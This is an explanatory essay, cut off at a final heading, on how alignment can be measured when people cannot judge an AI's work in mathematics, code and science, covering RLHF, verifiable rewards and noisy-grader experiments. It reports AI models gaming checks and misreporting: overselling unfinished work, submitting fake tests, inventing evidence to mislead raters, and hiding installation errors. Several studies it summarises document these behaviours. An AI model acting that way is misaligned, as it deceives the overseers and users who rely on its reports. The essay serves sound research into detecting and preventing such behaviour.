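# What Alignment Means When People Cannot Judge a Model's Work in Mathematics, Code and Science

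## The problem of judging work beyond one's ability

People usually call an AI system aligned when it does what its users or developers intend. Developers mostly check this by asking people to judge the system's work. This has become difficult in mathematics, programming and science because AI systems now produce work that the people judging it cannot follow, or could follow only after weeks of study that they do not have time for.

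A contributor to StaticCompiler.jl, an open-source package for the programming language Julia, submitted a change of some 22,000 lines that an AI model had written. In the forum thread *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, another developer said they would refuse such a change outright because they had neither the time nor the mental capacity to review it, could not maintain the package afterwards, and would not lend their credibility to code whose contents they did not know. The maintainer closed the submission. A volunteer can turn work away like this, but a rater whom a company pays to score a model's outputs has to enter a number or skip the task, and skipping leaves the company with nothing to train on. The rater can run the code, see that it seems to work, notice that the comments are tidy and give it six out of seven, but it is not at all clear what that score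 measures.

Mathematicians face the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic researcher released in November consists of millions of lines of computer code, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's release industrial pollution. Much of their essay is a polemic about the value of proofs that nobody has absorbed, which is separate from whether the proofs are correct. But they also point out that human attention is limited, which constrains judging as much as understanding, since a specialist who could referee one of these manuscripts in a month could not referee them all.

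### Trying and succeeding

Many researchers use "alignment" in a narrow sense, to mean that a system tries to do what the people it works for want. They treat whether it succeeds as a question of competence.

Suppose a user asks a model to prove a lemma, and the model returns a proof with a gap. The model may have searched for a valid proof and made a mistake, which is a failure of competence that a better model will probably fix. Or it may have been able to flag the gap but written "clearly" instead, because training rewarded confident proofs more highly. That is a failure of alignment, and a more capable model may only hide the gap better. The user can't tell from the proof which of these happened. A correct proof doesn't show that the model is aligned either, because the model might have bluffed if its search had failed.

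Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes behavior in current models that is closer to bluffing. It says they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The post calls this misalignment "in a mundane behavioral sense" and puts "try" in quotation marks when it describes models trying to make sloppy work look good. This caution is reasonable because nobody can directly observe whether a model is trying to do something.

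The field therefore needs an operational definition, which specifies the measurement that decides whether a term applies. Defining a fever as a body temperature above 38°C is operational, while defining it as the body fighting an illness is not, though the second definition may be closer to what a doctor cares about. Without an operational definition, two teams could disagree indefinitely about whether a model is aligned, and neither could train it to be more aligned, because training requires a numerical measure.

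*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions. The researchers wanted a model that acts as its users intend, and their main metric was which outputs a team of about 40 contractors preferred. They acknowledged that the contractors had not written most of the requests and so had to guess what the user had wanted. Honesty was even harder to measure, because that would require comparing what the model says with what it believes, and nobody could read its beliefs. The researchers instead measured whether its statements were true. Truthfulness and the contractors' approval are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the ones the researchers wanted to measure.

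Approval is often a good proxy because evaluating is easier than generating, a general principle that Leike (2023) states in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave as one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment work. Spectators who could never play professional sport can see who is winning, and buyers who could never build a phone can pick the one they like. So the usual operational definition, that qualified people approve of the output, applies to work well beyond what those people could produce themselves.

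Training on human feedback depends on a qualified judge. The judge is the person, program or model that scores an output. The ground truth is the correct verdict on that output, which exists whether or not anyone knows it. For example, a step in a proof either follows or doesn't, even if nobody can tell which. A judge is unqualified for a task when its verdicts do not reliably match the ground truth. Leike expects AI progress to keep raising the difficulty of the tasks models can do, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same. One example in his talk is a model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs in it. Once models take on tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably, Leike expects training on human feedback to start failing.

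Nothing visibly changes when a model's work becomes too hard for its raters to judge. They go on entering scores, but the scores now reflect how good the work looks to them. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a simulated hand that learned to hover in front of a ball instead of grasping it, because that looked like a grasp to the person judging. Hiring more raters does not help if they all see the scene from the same angle. Handing the judging to other models is not enough either. The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, passes promising AI arguments to two or three other models, asks them to find the mistake and then reads the argument critically as well. The models' objections often save time, but Idrissi writes that their agreement does not settle whether the argument is correct.

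Leike describes a difficulty in testing by experiment how badly unqualified judges do. A good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and have a known ground truth, but a task with the first two properties will usually lack the third. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an online essay, says that overseeing systems smarter than oneself is hard because there is no way to obtain the ground truth.

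### How verdicts become training

A wrong verdict can produce a misleading report, but it matters more when developers also use it to train a model. In this training loop, the model produces an output, the judge gives a verdict, and an update to the model makes outputs like the approved ones more likely. Two versions of this loop are the most common.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with human judgments of a system's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and video games. It was looking for a way to train systems on tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. A contractor without special expertise watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long,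 and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by assigning each clip a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent; if A leads by two points, it is about 88 per cent. The system then trained to raise its predicted score and produced new clips for the contractor to compare. For language models, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write sample answers first, then rank between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request, and trained the reward model on the rankings.

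Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program called the verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. Its verifier compares the model's answer with a stored one, or checks that the text obeys a stated constraint, and gives a reward of 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, used the same idea to train a model to reason. The model had to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set place, such as a box, where a simple rule could check it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code on prepared test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the update depended on each attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are correct, and correct answers earn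 1 and incorrect ones 0, each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. If all 16 earn the same reward, no attempt differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

This second loop has no rater who could get tired or be swayed by tidy comments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists where such checks exist: symbolic software or proof checkers such as Lean for mathematics, unit tests for code, databases for factual questions, and the final result for games. It lists only one type of failure, though a broad one, in which a model finds outputs that pass the check without being correct. DeepSeek-AI's verifier, for example, checked only the final answer, so a correct number at the end of a nonsensical argument earned full marks. This may be acceptable for a competition problem with a numerical answer, but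 not for a proof, where the argument is what the model has to produce.

An automatic verifier still depends on human judgement, because people write the answer key and choose the test cases, and the verifier is only as reliable as those choices. Whether the verdicts come from a person or a verifier, some wrong ones merely slow training down, while others give the model a pattern to learn. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model as if the contractor answered at random 10 per cent of the time. This is a sensible allowance for inattention, but it doesn't account for a contractor who is fooled by the same trick every time.

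### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Whether a judge is qualified depends on the task as well as the judge. Leike wrote about "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks in the newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in November 2024, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as the ends of a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria, which means that one can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. The 2026 paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

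A task can be fuzzy, meaning that nobody can write down a rule for judging it, and still be easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, give the example of saying whether a photograph contains a bus, which anyone can check by looking. They put writing in the same category, because people can tell whether a paragraph reads well and their feedback is therefore a reliable signal. They argue that models' success at writing is poor evidence for the common hope that ordinary training will also work for fuzzy tasks on which people's feedback is unreliable.

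Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, as all fuzzy tasks do, and people's judgement of the results is also, as Bowkis and colleagues put it, "systematically flawed". If judges erred in different directions, averaging their verdicts would cancel much of the error, but averaging can't remove a mistake they share. Their example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted on little evidence that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. A panel of the best judges alive would have approved a paper that assumed it. Experiment and new theory eventually corrected the physicists, as tends to happen in fields where people can test ideas easily, but a model trained on the panel's verdicts before then would have learned to assume the aether.

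Some researchers use "fuzzy" more loosely. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an online post about testing AI on realistic jobs, defines a task as fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether the goal was met. By that definition, the bus is not fuzzy, but a long proof in ordinary prose is, at least for most readers. Bowkis and colleagues would place the proof near the crisp end, because it has a definite standard (every step must follow) even when a particular reader cannot apply it. Their stricter usage seems more helpful here because it separates unclear standards from difficult checking, and the two need different remedies. A machine may be able to do the reading when the standard is clear and the reader is too slow, but it has nothing to check against when nobody can state the standard.

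Real work mixes crisp questions, such as whether a program passes its tests, with matters of judgement, such as whether those are the right tests. The post on realistic jobs also notes that tasks which are hard to grade tend to be left out of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, so benchmark scores overstate what the models can do. As one gold standard for grading such tasks, it suggests asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept the AI's code. This is a good standard as long as the maintainers are willing to read the code.

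### Three questions for any definition

Researchers have proposed many measurable definitions of "aligned" for cases where even qualified people cannot judge a model's work. We can compare these definitions by asking three questions.

A description of what is measured should name something a person or a program could record, such as a rating, a passed test or the winner of an argument. This measure will nearly always be a proxy, and it helps to know how much it differs from what it is intended to capture.

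A new method of evaluating a model's work rarely removes the need for a qualified judge. More often it shifts the need for competence to another task, such as writing tests or translating a theorem into a language a computer can check. Whoever does that task must be competent for the measurement to be valid, so the shift is worthwhile if somebody can do the new task.

A definition of alignment is not much use if almost any capable misaligned model would pass, however precise the measurement. The opposite mistake also matters, since a model that tries hard but lacks the skill will fail many measurements of alignment.

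Suppose the maintainer of the Julia package had adopted the rule that a model is aligned on this job if its code passes the tests that come with it. Nobody would need to be able to read 22,000 lines of code, but someone would still have to judge whether the tests exercise the features the users wanted. In this case the tests came with the submission, and the maintainer closed it, complaining in *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl* of unreviewed code "with fake tests". A model that deliberately wrote empty tests would pass every time, and so would one that left them empty by mistake, so the maintainer could not use the rule to distinguish misalignment from carelessness.

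The contributor's remedy was to remember to ask the model, at the end, whether it had left any tests as stubs or taken any shortcuts. This relies on the model's own report and requires very little of the person who reads it, but it catches only a model that reports its shortcuts when asked. A maintainer who wrote the tests personally, and kept them from the model until the code was finished, would do better. The model could no longer pass with empty tests, and its code would have to work in the cases the maintainer had thought to check.

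## Human approval as the measure: raters with too little time

Paid raters can check only what they think to check, and their time is limited. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well their approval measures alignment after a model has been trained to win it, when raters have only a few minutes for each output.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

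The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers so they could check both the raters and the model. The first used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Panels of three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers. The second task used difficult programming problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the unit tests for its problem, an average of 34.

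The raters were reasonably well suited to the work. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial round. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage on the screen, and ten minutes to judge a program, for which they could write and run tests. They earned more for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones.

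The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers trained them first to imitate good examples and then with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they looked at how raters checked programs. The raters wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS and 0 to the rest. This crude rule correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as a second rater did (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

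Raters then judged the model's outputs on 250 questions per task, from both before and after the training, without knowing which version had produced each one.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
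| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while true accuracy barely changed. The paper's abstract says the false positive rate rose by 24.1% and 18.3%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers about 59 per cent more often in the first setting and wrong programs about 62 per cent more often. The rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same questions, but the sample is fairly small, probably about a hundred per setting.

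The raters who had to read a passage were weak judges from the start. Most people can read about a fifth of such a passage in three minutes, and these raters erred about 40 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. After the model was trained on the verdicts about arguments, they did worse than guessing. Laziness doesn't explain the change, because these raters used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and those who judged programs took slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setting, so the change didn't come from a few gullible people.

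A developer who measured alignment by approval would have concluded that the training had worked.

### How wrong work came to look right

Before training, the model's wrong answers often had obvious flaws. It would start by defending one option and end up defending the other, or invent a quotation that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence now supported its answer. In one case it made up a passage of economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer to be correct. The trained model also argued consistently for one option, and its fallacies were harder to spot.

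Training also made wrong programs harder for raters to catch. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 per cent of the full APPS tests, and rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3 per cent. The trained model also wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters gave up on reading the code and relied on tests. It also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

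The model could have learned this without any idea of a rater. Training made programs that passed two easy tests more likely, whatever else was true of them, and people's own tests were much like those two. The researchers also trained the models with correct verdicts, using all the tests for the programs and the right answers for the stories. Accuracy then rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

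### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, set out to extend the study and found problems in its code. The code cut each story to 482 tokens during training. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and it answered no for about 88 per cent of the training stories. The reward models received none of the story. So in most cases the model being trained could not have worked out the right answer, and the reward models could not have favoured it for doing so.

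They repaired the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced the old model with a newer one that can handle long texts (Llama 3.1), and required the model to reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they put the shortened stories back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human raters.

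In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues said that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text, and that many companies shorten inputs too. The first point seems fair, since a person with three minutes cannot check most of the passage either. But a rater's lack of time does not justify hiding the story from the model being trained. The reading result therefore shows the effect of training on approval when the model usually cannot find the right answer. It is weak evidence about the effect on a model that can.

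The programming result looks more robust. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The run that used all the tests presumably had the same limits, yet raters became better calibrated after it. The result has a different weakness, because the training reward used two tests chosen to resemble what raters do instead of human verdicts.

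Nobody appears to have repeated the human study on a current model. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' reactions. The closest evidence for recent models concerns AI judges. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, and on one established benchmark 88 per cent of the judges' errors were false positives. The false positive rate rose from 20 to 37 per cent once a task ran past 16 steps, because the last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that the whole task was done. More time would not help such a judge much, because the screenshots lack the evidence it needs.

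### A rater who sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically. In the model, a sequence of events s has a true value G(s) to the rater, who sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The rater judges from o how probable each possible sequence is, then gives a score, G_obs(s), equal to the average value of those sequences weighted by their probabilities. Standard RLHF assumes the rater sees everything that happened, so it trains the system to maximise G_obs, which measures how good the events look to the rater, instead of G.

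In one of their examples, an AI assistant has to install a piece of software. It can install it normally, use a command that suppresses error messages, or skip the job. The log is empty both when the assistant skips the job and when the installation fails with its errors suppressed. In this illustration, with invented numbers, a working installation is worth 6 to the user, skipping is worth 0 and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Installation works half the time. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a hidden failure and a 75 per cent chance that the assistant skipped the job, and so values the log at 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 0 = −1.5.

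| What the assistant does | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, shows errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 1 |
| Installs, hides errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 2.25 |
| Skips the job | 0 | −1.5 |

The best behaviour is to attempt the install and show any errors, but training on this rater's feedback teaches the assistant to hide them. A rater who put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds would remove this incentive, because a log with no error message would look worse to them than one with an error message.

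Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The overestimation error of a sequence of events is G_obs(s) − G(s) when that is positive, and zero otherwise. A system shows deceptive inflation if its behaviour both has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater than the truly best behaviour. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 2.25 and the apparent value from 1 to 2.25, so both conditions hold.

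The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a system does worse work to stop the rater from underestimating it. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gives childhood examples of both faults in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* on AXRP. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch is engaging in deceptive inflation, while one who carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents look up from the television and see it is engaging in overjustification. The paper's main theorem is that if events fully determine what the rater observes, and the behaviour that looks best is not actually best, the trained system must show at least one of the two faults.

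Emmons stresses that the definition is not about what goes on inside the system, which may have found the trick by trial and error. This means nobody has to establish whether a model is "trying" to deceive. But whoever applies the definition must know the true value of what happened, and the rater's problem is that they don't.

### Correcting for what the rater believes

If developers knew what a rater believed had happened, they could apply the approval to that event instead of the real one. For example, a rater who thought the simulated hand had grasped the ball, when it was only hovering in front of it, was right to approve of grasping, and the mistake was to reward the hovering. Lang and colleagues tried this correction on four toy cases in which the ordinary method failed. It led to the best behaviour in three, one of them by what they consider luck. The correction cannot always work,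 because some of a user's preferences never affect the feedback. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so ratings cannot show how much the user minds losing them.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) make the idea less demanding by assuming that a rater thinks in features, such as "the ball is in the hand", rather than having a probability for every possible course of events. Each feature has a value, and the score is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present.

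Lang and Forré mention features such as the correctness of an attempted proof, which a rater may be unable to assess even with the whole proof on the page. Suppose a rater cares about correctness and clarity, and believes that every clear proof is correct and every unclear one is not. The ratings then show only the combined value of the two features, not whether the rater would want a clear proof that is wrong. Ratings of a few clear proofs that the rater knows to be wrong would separate the two values. Lang and Forré's general condition, which they call completeness, requires the rater's beliefs to vary enough across all the observations to cover every combination of features that can occur.

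The method also needs a model of the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that this model need not be exact, as long as it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, but this is a preliminary proposal in a purely theoretical paper. For mathematics, the harder requirement seems to be identifying which proofs are correct, so that the method can reward them. We already know that the rater wants correct proofs, but a rater's beliefs do not contain that information. The ability to judge proofs would have to come from the AI model whose representations the developers use.

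### Whether biased ratings must misalign a model

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of human ratings also predicts the errors, and a powerful system that maximised such ratings would kill the people who gave them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue with Eli Tyre, John Wentworth defends much of this. He argues that whenever ratings differ from what people really want during training, a system that pursues ratings earns more reward than one that pursues what people want, so training favours the first. Tyre accepts much of this but asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be fatal, when it might only lose some value where it is wrong.

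Another reply is that neural networks tolerate many wrong labels, and developers do rely on data with many of them. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, audited Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of human preferences between pairs of answers. They compared each human choice with those of eight highly rated reward models. For 7 per cent of the pairs, none of the eight agreed with the human, and for another 19 per cent only one to three did. In one pair, the original rater had preferred an answer that suggested asking a dog what it wanted for Christmas to one that suggested a dog bed and toys. The team then had three people relabel a sample. Where these people and all eight reward models disagreed with the original label, 64 per cent of the disagreements were due to plain mistakes, and the rest to causes such as differences in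 taste or two equally bad answers.

People have trained usable models on this dataset for years, which supports the reply, but the errors still reduce the models' quality. GPT-4 compared a model that Yeh and colleagues trained on a cleaned version with one trained on the original, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77 per cent of the comparisons. This kind of audit can also miss a weakness that most judges share, such as a liking for confident prose. The eight reward models were themselves trained on preference data, so a shared weakness would appear as agreement.

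The two sides first differ over that blind spot. Yudkowsky's argument is about errors that follow a pattern a model can learn, while the reply is about how many labels are wrong. A commenter on the dialogue states the optimistic case formally, writing the rating as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If X is independent of V and extreme values of both are rare enough, selecting ever harder for U still raises V without limit. A second commenter objects that independence is the wrong assumption for a misspecified reward. The APPS experiment supports this objection, because the rater's error depended on how the code was written.

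Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is a well-studied error of this sort. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats it as a property of people's preferences, which even a perfectly fitted reward model would reproduce. According to the summary of its analysis in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), training at first pushes a model to agree more if, among the answers it already gives, those that agree with the user receive a higher average reward than the rest. A bias in the ratings that leaves these averages equal gives no such initial push.

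The sides also differ on how easily a model can earn reward honestly. Chandna and colleagues also used an imperfect reward model, and accuracy still rose by 23 points once the model could read the story. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that biased ratings must produce a misaligned model, at least for a small model and a modest amount of training. Wentworth's argument is mainly about much stronger systems, which would understand the rating process well enough to aim directly for high ratings. Tyre suspects that simpler lessons, such as not harming people, would take hold earlier in training and might survive. Present experiments can't settle that part of the disagreement, but researchers can measure how many wrong verdicts a model tolerates, and of what kind, by corrupting a chosen share of labels they know to be correct and training on the result.

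## Random errors by the judge: training on flipped grades

The simplest errors a judge can make are unrelated to how the work looks, as when an examiner ticks the wrong box. If all of a judge's errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether an output is correct, two numbers describe the judge completely. The false positive rate, a, is the probability that the judge accepts an incorrect output, and the false negative rate, b, is the probability that it rejects a correct one.

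### What a flipped grade does to the reward

Suppose an accepted output earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The judge accepts a correct output with probability 1 − b, so correct outputs earn 1 − b on average. Incorrect outputs earn a on average. The model can learn only from the difference:

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts contain no information about correctness, and −1 for a judge who is always wrong.

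An incorrect output earns a reward of a, and a correct one earns a + J. Because both include a, that part of the reward doesn't help the model learn which outputs are correct. The method used to train DeepSeek-R1 removes it by subtracting the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem from each attempt's reward. If a share s of the attempts is correct, the average reward is a + Js. A correct attempt is then (a + J) − (a + Js) = J(1 − s) above the average, and an incorrect one is Js below it. Both differences are proportional to J, and neither depends on a.

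Dividing the scores by the standard deviation, σ, changes their size but not their sign. Here σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q = a + Js is the share of attempts the judge accepts.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 16 attempts, four of them correct. The scores are approximate averages, and scores in real groups vary around them.

| Judge | a | b | J | Score of a correct attempt | Score of an incorrect attempt |
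|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Competent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | +1.31 | −0.44 |
| Accepts 60% of everything | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds wrong proofs slightly more convincing | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

The competent judge's grades make correct proofs more likely, though a little more slowly than a perfect judge's would. The judge who accepts 60 per cent of all proofs, right or wrong, still gives different grades within each group, so the model keeps changing, but in no consistent direction. With the last judge, each update makes wrong proofs slightly more likely, and the effect accumulates over training.

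The share of correct verdicts is a poor guide to J. A judge who rejected all 16 attempts would judge 12 of them correctly but have a J of 0. J can also be negative when the error rate is high, which the rate alone does not show. If half of the trained model's reading answers were correct, the raters who misjudged 58.5 per cent of them had a J of about −0.17, although their errors were not random.

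### Slower learning or the wrong lesson

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when such updates continue. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem incorrectly. In the simplest version of their analysis, p changes over time as

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice for different reasons. An update needs both right and wrong attempts to compare, and a probability that is already close to 0 or 1 is hard to move. Both make learning fastest on problems of middling difficulty. A model that never solves a problem stays stuck, because the judge has no correct attempt to reward.

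Everything in the equation except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J alone determines whether errors shrink or grow. If J is above 0, errors shrink towards zero, and noise in the judge's grades affects only how quickly. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is below 0, errors grow until the model gets everything wrong.

That answer depends on the training setup. Many developers add a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that p then settles where the penalty and the reward balance, which prevents total collapse under a bad judge. But a judge with a lower J also leaves more errors permanently, at least if the penalty stays the same.

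They tested the theory without this penalty on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. It trained on 10,239 Python problems, making eight attempts at each. Unit tests supplied the true grades, and the researchers flipped each grade independently with the chosen probabilities. After 1,410 updates, or two passes through the problems, they tested the model on 594 others, averaging five runs for each setting. Before training, it had solved about 12.8 per cent of them.

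| J | a | b | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction matches the prediction in every row. Training with the error rates in the last row, which are the same as those of the judge who finds wrong proofs slightly more convincing, destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. This effect is surprisingly large for a J so close to zero, given that a J of 0.3 added only two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that a deteriorating model may write longer answers. The training software gives no reward to answers it has to cut off, so longer answers would add false negatives and lower J further.

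The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The division by σ may be part of the reason. If 12.8 per cent of programs are correct, a judge with a = 0.7 accepts about 74 per cent of attempts, and roughly five in six of those are incorrect. A judge with b = 0.7 accepts about 4 per cent, all of them correct. The first judge's rewards vary more, so σ is larger and the useful difference shrinks. The paper cites its analysis of late training as support for this finding, but that analysis seems to imply the opposite, because errors fall faster near the end of training when there are no false negatives. The models tested were also far from that stage.

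None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one in two passes through the training data. The experiment therefore confirms that noise slows learning, but it was too short to show that the noisy runs eventually reach the same result.

### Fresh noise on every pass

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much more tolerance of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B, a newer and larger model, on 374 short Python exercises and tested it on 90 others. Each exercise has three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, they inverted the test results of all 16 attempts at an exercise together, with a probability (the noise rate) that ranged from 0 to 50 per cent. Since a and b both equal the noise rate, J is one minus twice that rate.

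| Noise rate | J | Best average score on the test exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 90.0% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89.4% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7% |
| 50% | 0 | 59.9% |

The untrained model scored 48.7 per cent, so a J of 0.4 reduced a gain of 41 points by only two, while in the other experiment a J of 0.3 removed more than half of the gain. The length of training probably explains much of the difference. With 48 exercises in each batch, the model had seen every exercise about 33 times after 260 batches, and the researchers drew new noise each time. A grade that is wrong on one pass is usually right on the next, so the errors largely average out. If noise mainly slows learning, it should matter less in a long run on a small set of easy exercises.

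Training still helped when J was 0, which seems to contradict the theory. However, the setup also had a fixed penalty for leaving out the block of code that the noise did not affect. The model could therefore keep learning to present its answer properly even when the grades carried no information about whether the program worked.

Two kinds of noise with the same J can also have different effects. At a noise rate of 10 per cent, the best score over a fixed period of training was 89.1 per cent when whole groups were inverted, 86.4 per cent when the results of individual attempts were flipped, and 85.4 per cent when single tests were flipped. Inverting whole groups gives the model either exactly the right training signal or exactly the opposite one, and the average is 0.8 times the right one. Individual flips scramble the ranking within the group before the method divides by σ. Most of these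 comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text. At 20 per cent noise, the estimate for late in training is compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That range reflects variation between runs on the same 90 exercises, but not between exercises. A small trial on graduate-level science questions also found almost no loss. The model's score rose from 54.0 to 60.0 per cent with clean grades and to 60.3 per cent with 30 per cent noise, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

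### When the answer key is wrong

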